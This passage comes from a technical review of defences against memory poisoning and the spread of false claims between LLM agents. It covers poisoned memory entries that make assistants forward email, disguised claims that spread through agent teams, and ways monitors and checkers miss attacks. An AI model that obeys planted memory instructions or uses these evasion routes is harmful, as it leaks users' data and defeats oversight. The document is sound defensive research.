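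The wording of the saved entry seemed to matter for GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5. In that follow-up, they leaked the email in 11 of the 17 runs where they had saved a plain instruction to forward it. They leaked nothing in the other 23 runs, where they had saved a warning, a request to verify the rule, or nothing that included the attacker's address.

### Checks before saving and records of origin

Das and colleagues compared four rules that ordinary software can enforce, using attacks that a model refined against each one:

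- Save only the user's own messages.
- Save nothing more in a session once the agent has read untrusted data.
- Limit each entry to 80 characters, so that a hostile instruction may be cut short or split up.
- Label entries that may derive from untrusted data, and block sending in any session that reads such data or retrieves such an entry.

The last rule applies information-flow labels like those in FIDES to memory. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with two types of memory after 100 harmless sessions.

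| Rule | Searchable chat history: attack success | Searchable chat history: utility | Mem0: attack success | Mem0: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 80% | 94% |
| Save only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | 10% | 76% |
| Save nothing after untrusted data | 5% | 71% | 5% | 66% |
| 80-character limit | 30% | 89% | 20% | 79% |
| Label entries and block sending | 0% | 71% | 0% | 65% |

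Utility here is an average over seven kinds of task, so it doesn't show where the assistant fails completely. Under the labelling rule, the assistant can't read an email and then reply to it unless the user steps in. An assistant that saves only the user's messages forgets its own proposals, such as a plan it suggested last week. With searchable chat history, its success at tasks that depend on those proposals fell from 95% to 25%. Das and colleagues found that saving only the user's messages still suited heavy email users, while people who mainly want the assistant to remember things did better with the rule against saving after untrusted data.

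The labels used by Das and colleagues stopped every attack, whereas Leong's "not validated" mark stopped none. Leong relied on the model to act on the mark, but Das and colleagues have software read the label and withhold the sending tools. They prove that this blocks the leak if the label follows untrusted text into every entry derived from it. The rule would not stop an agent that copied hostile text into an unlabelled note. *PerMIT* (2026) also stores tool output as untrusted, and adds a separate reader and a confirmation step.

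Summarising is a weaker check. When Xu and colleagues had a model summarise each conversation before saving it, the planted preference reached memory only 61% to 64% of the time, but the attack worked whenever it did.

*Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* describes a system for catching honest mistakes, such as the wrong deadline in the office assistant's notes. The system checks whether information is true before saving it and stores disputed claims separately.

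### Separate stores

A developer can also give each user or task its own memory, so that hostile text saved in one can't turn up in another. In some of Yang and colleagues' tests, banking, travel, Slack and office tasks shared one memory. With four of the five memory systems, text aimed at one kind of task also caused harmful actions in others, though less often. Separate memories would block that route, but an assistant that learned the user's travel dates while booking a flight couldn't use them to arrange a meeting.

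Xu and colleagues tested a different split, with the developer's rules in one store and the user's preferences in another. The split alone left the attack success rate between 50% and 100%. They then added an instruction that the rules always take priority. On LangChain, this brought the rate down to 8.3% for GPT-5 mini and 2.8% for Claude, but only to 63.9% for Gemini. On LlamaIndex, the rates were 5.6% for GPT-5 mini, 58.3% for Claude and 100% for Gemini.

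When the agent retrieves text from both stores, the software puts it in the same context, which ends the separation. The defence then depends on the model following the text from the right store.

### Comparing entries on retrieval

Sometimes a memory entry isn't clearly harmful until the agent uses it. A note to deal with urgent-looking emails first is reasonable for a busy user, but it helps an attacker who later sends a fake urgent email. Checking the note alone when it is saved can miss this risk because the fake email hasn't arrived yet. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned entries.

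A-MemGuard instead checks entries against one another when a request comes in:

1. It retrieves several related entries, four in the main tests.
2. For each entry, the model explains how it applies to the request, and the system reduces the explanation to a short chain of steps.
3. The system scores how far each chain departs from the others and drops the entries behind any outliers.
4. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons" in a separate memory. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons, and revises the plan if it resembles one of them.

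If ρ₁ to ρ_K are the chains from K entries, the system keeps entry i only if:

S(ρᵢ, {ρ₁, …, ρ_K}) ≤ τ

Here S measures how much a chain differs from the group, and τ is the largest difference allowed. If three entries lead the agent to check who sent an urgent email and a fourth leads it to obey the email at once, the fourth should stand out.

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard with GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model. In an agent that handles health records, attacks succeeded every time without a defence and 6.4% to 36.2% of the time with A-MemGuard. When a model audited entries one at a time instead, attacks still succeeded at least 72.3% of the time. The benefit was smaller in a question-answering test, where one rate fell only from 48.1% to 42.9%. The paper's headline reduction of more than 95% matches the drop in how often the health agent retrieved poisoned entries, but no final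 attack success rate fell by that much.

A-MemGuard cut the success rate of a different attack from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini. This attack planted entries through ordinary-looking conversations. A-MemGuard kept accuracy on harmless requests higher than the other defences did, but accuracy on health records still fell from 83.0% to 71.3% in one of the four setups.

The method needs enough good entries to compare. In one setup, attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time when the agent retrieved two entries and 4.3% when it retrieved eight. With only one entry there is nothing to compare, so the adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. A new user, or anyone with an unusual request, may therefore get little protection. The comparison might also reject a correct entry that disagrees with older ones, for example after the user changes banks.

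Wei and colleagues assume that only a small share of the memory is hostile. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker adds enough consistent forgeries to form a majority. The rival defence uses labels that record where entries came from and looks for forged reasoning. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das also look beyond the entries' content to their metadata, where coordinated attacks can leave a pattern.

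A simpler check on retrieval removes the dangerous part of an entry. Leong tried deleting forwarding instructions from recalled text, along with any email address that the user hadn't just mentioned. On three models, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero. However, an attacker could disguise the address, and the check doesn't cover document search.

### Expiry and rollback

Deleting a hostile entry may not remove every copy of it, because an agent that retrieves hostile text can write it into new notes. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. In the tailored attacks on Letta, 52.9% of the sessions that retrieved hostile text retrieved both the original and a copy. In Leong's tests, four of the nine open models saved the planted text under more than one name in nearly every undefended run, so deleting the forwarding rule could leave the attacker's address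 behind.

Restoring an earlier version of the memory removes the copies too, but it deletes every good note saved since then, and someone has to work out when the attack began. OWASP released a tool for this, Agent Memory Guard, in mid-2026, according to *How to Prevent AI Memory Poisoning*, a guide from Vectorize, which sells memory software. The tool screens each read and write and can return the memory to a saved snapshot.

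Entries can also expire. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that keeps a quality record with each entry and retires those that are out of date or conflict with others. In all 16 comparisons, agents completed more tasks with this system than with the best earlier method, but the tests measured reliability rather than resistance to attack. The attack that Das and colleagues studied still worked after 100 sessions, so a time limit would have to be short to stop it. A limit that short would also delete many facts the user wanted the assistant to remember.

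## How far does a failure spread between agents, and what stops it?

Agents in a team can pass on hostile text through the messages they send each other, even without a shared memory. In 2024, researchers showed that a malicious prompt could copy itself from one agent to the next. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi used Morris II to show this between email assistants, and Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari used Prompt Infection to show it within teams of agents. More recent experiments track an ordinary false claim, which can spread without any instruction to copy it.

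### How one agent's output becomes another's input

In a team of agents, the application adds one agent's output to the context of the next. Suppose the office assistant misreads an email and tells the scheduling agent that Project X is due on 3 June, when the real deadline is 30 June. The scheduling agent hasn't seen the email, so it books a final review for 2 June and asks another agent to prepare slides by then. A reviewer agent compares the slides with the booking and finds that they match.

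In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say an agent has adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without it. By this definition, the agent that prepared the slides has adopted the wrong deadline even if the slides never mention a date, in which case a search for "3 June" would miss the error.

A reviewer often repeats an earlier agent's error because it reads the other agents' work rather than the original evidence. In one team that Xie and colleagues tested, a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a reviewer worked in sequence, and the reviewer saw only what the other three had produced. By that stage, both the design and the code may assume the same false claim, so the two are consistent. If several agents have repeated the claim, they can also appear to have reached it independently.

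Anthropic warns of a related problem with sub-agents, such as the workers in AgentSys that read untrusted text for the main agent. Developers may trust a sub-agent's answer more than a raw tool result because it comes from their own system. An injection that manipulates the sub-agent would then reach the main agent with more authority than it had in the original text. Labels like those in FIDES avoid this if the answer keeps the label of the text it came from.

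### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues describe the spread of a false claim in much the same way as the spread of a disease. They treat a team as a network, with a link from each agent to every agent that reads its output. The model has two main quantities. β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from one upstream agent in one round of messages, and δ is the chance that an agent that holds the claim drops it. An agent's chance of holding the claim in the next round is:

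s′ = (1 − δ)s + (1 − s)[1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂) … (1 − βsₖ)]

Here s is the agent's current chance of holding the claim, and s₁ to sₖ are the chances for the k agents whose output it reads. The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that adopts the claim from at least one of the others.

For a decentralised team of five, in which every agent read every other agent's messages, the best fit was β = 0.37. If one upstream agent holds the claim, an agent that doesn't yet hold it has a 37% chance of adopting it in the next round. If two upstream agents hold it, the chance is:

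1 − (1 − 0.37)² ≈ 0.60

When all four colleagues repeat the claim, the figure is about 84%. The model assumes that each exposure has an independent effect, even if all four got the claim from the same source.

When few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that it will start to spread if:

βρ > δ

The symbol ρ stands for the network's spectral radius. If every agent forwards each message it receives to everyone who reads its output, the number of copies in a network with loops eventually grows by an average factor of ρ per round. In the team of five, each agent has four readers, so ρ is 4 and βρ is 1.48. The fitted recovery rate, δ, was only 0.025, so a defence would have to reduce β to about 0.006 to prevent early growth.

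The rule doesn't work for a one-way chain, because it only shows whether a claim can build up by circulating, and a claim can pass down a chain without circulating. The copies stop at the last agent, so ρ is zero and the rule predicts no growth, however readily each agent accepts the previous agent's output. But in the chain that Xie and colleagues tested, 92% of the agents had picked up the planted text by the end.

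The fitted values come from a test in which agents passed on a meaningless random codeword, so β = 0.37 measures how readily an agent repeats text, not how readily it believes a falsehood. The model's typical error was about 4 percentage points for the decentralised team, but rose to about 17 points across records of simulated attacks with actual false claims. Xie and colleagues present the growth rule as a rough guide, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

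### Measured spread in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested how far a false claim would spread through teams of three or four agents, built in six common frameworks. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had adopted it. Some teams included a reviewer or a quality checker, but these roles didn't reliably stop the claim.

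How fast the claim spread depended on how the agents were connected. In a chain, it moved forward one agent at a time. In teams with a coordinator, it spread quickly to the workers once the coordinator had adopted it. In group chats, where every agent reads every message, it had reached all the agents by the third step.

Putting the claim in an agent's instructions almost guarantees that the agent will accept it, so the test shows what happens after one agent has made a mistake, but not how easily an outsider could cause one. In another experiment, the claim arrived as an ordinary message. A blunt version of the claim rarely affected the final result. When the researchers worded it to fit in with the team's work, it affected the result in at least 76.7% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the figure was 31.7% to 51.7%, depending on the task and the wording.

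CrewAI and LangGraph both use a coordinator with workers, yet the well-disguised claims succeeded almost every time in LangGraph. A team's vulnerability therefore depends on both its layout and how its framework reuses and forwards messages.

A coordinator can also limit how far an error spreads. When the false claim started with a single worker, only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI adopted it. Workers in these teams communicate mainly through the coordinator, so the claim usually had to get past it to reach other workers.

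Late correction leaves more to undo. Xie and colleagues found that a failure had affected an average of 1.0 round of work before a correction at the second step, and 3.9 rounds before one at the sixth. They didn't measure how often the team accepted the correction, so the result doesn't show that agents become harder to persuade.

### When later agents correct the error

In other experiments, errors shrank as they passed between agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. A score from 0 to 1 measured how much of each answer was unsupported. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

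Later agents corrected 35.2% of the claims tracked from one answer to the next and weakened another 19.4%. They left 21.3% as unsupported as before, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In 3.8% of cases, they spoiled or removed something that had been right. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so some of the improvement came from saying less.

The choice of models probably explains part of the improvement too. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, which suggests that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always went third. In a separate test that varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last. Reading earlier answers seems to help, but this test suggests that it lowers the score by about a fifth, while the main result suggests more than a third.

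Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared an error that reaches the whole team with one that reaches a single agent. They used six team designs, three Qwen models, and questions whose answers depend on facts from several Wikipedia passages. When all the agents that read the shared input received the same false information, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

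These results may not conflict with those of Xie and colleagues. In the single-agent test, the rest of the team still had accurate material to compare with the false information. The agents in the photosynthesis chains could draw on what they had learned in training. But no model learns in training whether a particular company has moved its data, so the agents that read the outdated notice had little reason to doubt it. None of the three groups tested this explanation directly.

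If the explanation is right, a reviewer is more useful when it can see the original evidence. A reviewer that reads the email about Project X could notice that the deadline is 30 June, but a hostile email could deceive the reviewer as well as the assistant. Jamshidi and colleagues didn't test attacks. They describe runs with planted errors but give no separate results for them, so the 35.2% correction rate doesn't show how agents would handle a claim designed to survive review.

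### Predicting which teams are vulnerable

The model with β and δ treats every agent in a team as equally gullible. REPA, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, measures each agent separately. The researchers run the same task with and without a planted error, then score how much each agent's input and output have changed. They do this for four kinds of error, including factual mistakes and claims without support. For each agent, they estimate:

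change in input = A × (changes arriving from the source and from upstream agents)

change in output = M × (change in input)

A describes how errors from different places combine in the agent's context, and M describes what the agent does with them. Both are tables of numbers, because one kind of error can lead to another. In a simplified case with only one kind of error, M is a single number for each agent. If three agents in a row have values of 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2, and each agent's full change in output reaches the next, the final change is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.2, or 48% of the original. The second agent halves the error it receives, and the third increases it by 20%. If there are several routes to the final answer, REPA adds up their effects.

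Yu and colleagues checked whether these measurements could predict how strongly new errors would affect the final output. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual rankings match exactly. REPA averaged 0.84 across the three models. A method that linked the original error directly to the final output, leaving out the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

REPA was only slightly better than that method at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It can therefore help a developer identify which of several designs is most at risk, but it is much less useful for estimating how large the damage would be. Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements for each agent, and a developer would presumably have to repeat them after changing the model or the instructions.

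The same approach can help locate a fault. When the researchers disabled one agent, REPA identified the right one 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method based only on how much each agent had changed. In a separate test, they disabled agents' functions, used REPA to choose one agent, and restored its original instructions. Accuracy rose from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of a healthy team. A disabled agent is easier to recognise than a deceived one that otherwise works normally, so these results may not apply to attacks.

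### Checking each claim before the next agent reads it

Xie and colleagues' own defence is a layer of software that sits between the agents and checks their messages. It leaves the agents and the links between them as they are:

1. A model splits each message into separate claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims that the layer has already confirmed. The layer accepts a claim that follows from the record, blocks one that contradicts it, and marks any other as uncertain.
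3. Depending on the setting, the layer may look for outside evidence on the uncertain claims and have a model judge them.
4. If the message contains a blocked claim, the layer returns the whole message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a limited number of attempts, it removes any claim that still contradicts the record and sends the rest.

If the record gives 30 June as the deadline for Project X, the layer would send the assistant's message about 3 June back. If the record contains no deadline, the claim is uncertain. The fast setting passes uncertain claims on with a warning. The balanced setting checks them only if they come from agents that combine, summarise or decide, because their mistakes reach more of the team. The strict setting checks every uncertain claim.

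The researchers tested the layer on one framework for each of three layouts and compared it with three other defences. In the first, agents reviewed their own messages before sending them. In the second, AGrail, a model checked whole messages and replaced unsafe ones with a placeholder. The third, a control-flow guard, restricted which agent could act next.

| Defence | Runs that kept the false claim out of the final result | Runs with a usable result free of the claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
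|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Claim checking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

In a separate test, unprotected teams kept the claim out of the final result only 2.2% of the time, using about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds. The fast setting used roughly three times as many tokens, and the strict setting eight times as many. The fast setting gave most of the benefit, so the strict one makes sense only where a mistake would be very serious.

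AGrail and the control-flow guard often kept the false claim out of the final result by preventing the team from producing a usable result. The layer splits a message into claims, so it can remove one sentence and keep the rest, which probably explains much of its advantage.

When the researchers let the layer check claims but not block them, only 3.1% of runs kept the false claim out, and the checks still used about 35,000 tokens. The agents evidently kept using claims that the layer had found to be false or uncertain.

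The 89% figure is an average that includes weaker results. A third of the runs used the bluntly worded claim, which seldom worked even without a defence. Without those runs, the fast setting's average falls to about 86%. On LangGraph, one style of disguised claim got past the fast setting in 41.7% of runs, and another got past all three settings in 23.3%.

The growth rule also suggests that the layer slows the spread without ending it. On LangGraph, the fast setting reduced the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents with the claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But the researchers estimated δ as zero, so βρ was still larger than δ, and the claim might have reached more of the team in a longer conversation.

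The record of confirmed claims is another weak point. In a test on hand-labelled examples, the small model wrongly accepted 2.3% of the claims that didn't follow from the evidence. Because it accepted few claims, these mistakes made up a fifth of everything it accepted. A false claim in the record could later make the layer block true ones. The layer may also block correct updates. If the deadline for Project X moves to 15 July, the first message about the change contradicts the record, and Xie and colleagues describe no step that checks whether the record is out of date.

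The researchers built the knowledge base that the layer used for its checks, and the test tasks had answers that the layer could look up. A company would need an equivalent source for its own projects. The researchers also left out attackers who watch how the team reacts and adjust their messages.

### Detecting a spreading attack

The claim-checking layer looks at what messages say. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, look at how strongly agents influence one another. Their monitor covers four channels: messages, shared memory, tool results and the way agents carry out their actions. After each turn, it works as follows:

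1. For each pair of agents and each channel, CASPIAN estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict what the other does next, beyond what the second agent's own history would predict.
2. It combines the estimates into one table and calculates λ₁ and λ₂, the strengths of the two strongest patterns of influence in the team. From these it calculates the gap g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁.
3. It issues a preliminary warning if λ₁ and the total λ₁ + λ₂ have both risen and the gap has narrowed.
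4. It confirms the attack at once if the influence has also shifted abruptly or spread over several channels, provided that a strong enough path runs through the team. Otherwise it waits for 1/g turns, rounded up, and confirms the attack if the warning was present for at least half of them and such a shift or spread occurred.

In the harmless runs, one pattern of influence stayed much stronger than the others, even when the agents were busy. During attacks, the second pattern came closer in strength to the first as agents began to reinforce one another by several routes. CASPIAN waits for up to four turns if the gap is 0.25 when the warning starts, and decides sooner if the gap is wider.

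Venkatesh and colleagues ran 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in each of four frameworks. They compared detectors with the alarm threshold set so that 5% of harmless runs would trigger it. On AutoGen, CASPIAN detected 86.8% of the attacks overall and 79.2% within five turns of the start. BlindGuard, one of the strongest rival detectors, detected 64.5% overall and 52.1% within five turns. A language model that read the full record of each run afterwards detected 71.3%. Across all four frameworks, CASPIAN detected an average of 79.0% of attacks overall and 74.3% within five turns, and it added less than 1% to the running time.

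When the monitor had access only to the messages between agents, its detection rate fell from 79.0% to 61.2%. Much of the evidence was in shared memory, tool results and actions, which a company may not record in enough detail.

A 5% false alarm rate is high for a system that runs all day. If 10 of 1,000 runs contain an attack, CASPIAN would detect about eight of them and raise about 50 false alarms. Some warnings would also come late. In the group chats that Xie and colleagues tested, the false claim had reached every agent by the third step, though the two studies may count steps differently.

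Venkatesh and colleagues didn't test attackers who try to avoid this kind of monitoring. The 79% may not hold against such attackers, given the classifiers that did well on fixed attacks and badly on adaptive ones.

CASPIAN also tries to identify the agent where an attack began. For successful attacks, it was right 86.0% of the time in its best setting and 72.8% in its worst. It correctly identified all three of the starting agent, the main amplifier and the main go-between in about half of cases at best.

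### Signed messages, rate limits and automatic cut-offs

A digital signature lets the recipient check that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. If the signed text includes a time or a serial number, the recipient can also reject an old message that an attacker sends again. These checks would stop an outsider who poses as a member of the team. But the recipient can't tell from a signature whether the sender was deceived. In the test where a false claim reached every agent in five frameworks, real members of the team sent all the messages, so signatures would not have stopped the claim from spreading.

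Anthropic notes that signatures on outside tools don't protect against prompt injection. Signatures still help trace a false claim back through a team of agents, because they make the record of who sent what hard to forge.

A rate limit caps how many messages an agent may send, or actions it may take, in a given time. It should slow a self-copying prompt that sends itself to a whole address book, which gives people longer to react. In the model with β and δ, however, a limit doesn't change the chance that any one message will persuade its reader. The office assistant can give the scheduling agent the wrong deadline in one message, and a limit strict enough to block that message would also block the team's ordinary work.

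An automatic cut-off, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, stops an agent or the whole team when a set condition is met. The claim-checking layer has a narrower one, which drops a disputed claim after several failed rewrites and lets the work continue. AGrail and the control-flow guard blocked so broadly that they left few usable results, which suggests that the narrower kind is more practical.

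A cut-off also depends on the alarm that triggers it. If CASPIAN's alarms stopped agents automatically, the 50 false alarms in the earlier example would interrupt 50 harmless runs. When CASPIAN misidentified where an attack began, the cut-off would sometimes stop the wrong agent and leave the deceived one running. An attacker might also trigger the cut-off to shut down a service.

Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has already sent. If someone switched off the office assistant, the scheduling agent would still have the wrong deadline in its context, and perhaps in its notes. A developer would need to find and correct those copies before restarting the team.

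Separate credentials make a cut-off less disruptive. According to Anthropic, revoking the token for a Claude Cowork session doesn't affect the user's own access.

The cascade experiments by Xie, Jamshidi, Yu, Venkatesh and their colleagues didn't measure how signatures or rate limits affect the spread of an error. Xie and colleagues included a cut-off in their layer but didn't report its effect separately. Their teams of agents also had no more than five members, so the results are weak evidence about networks of hundreds.

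Cut-offs are harder to apply when the agents belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can act on any of them. If several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, each depends partly on the others. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, so a company can stop its own assistant and refuse messages from a supplier's agent, but it can't make the supplier correct a false deadline that the company's assistant has already sent.
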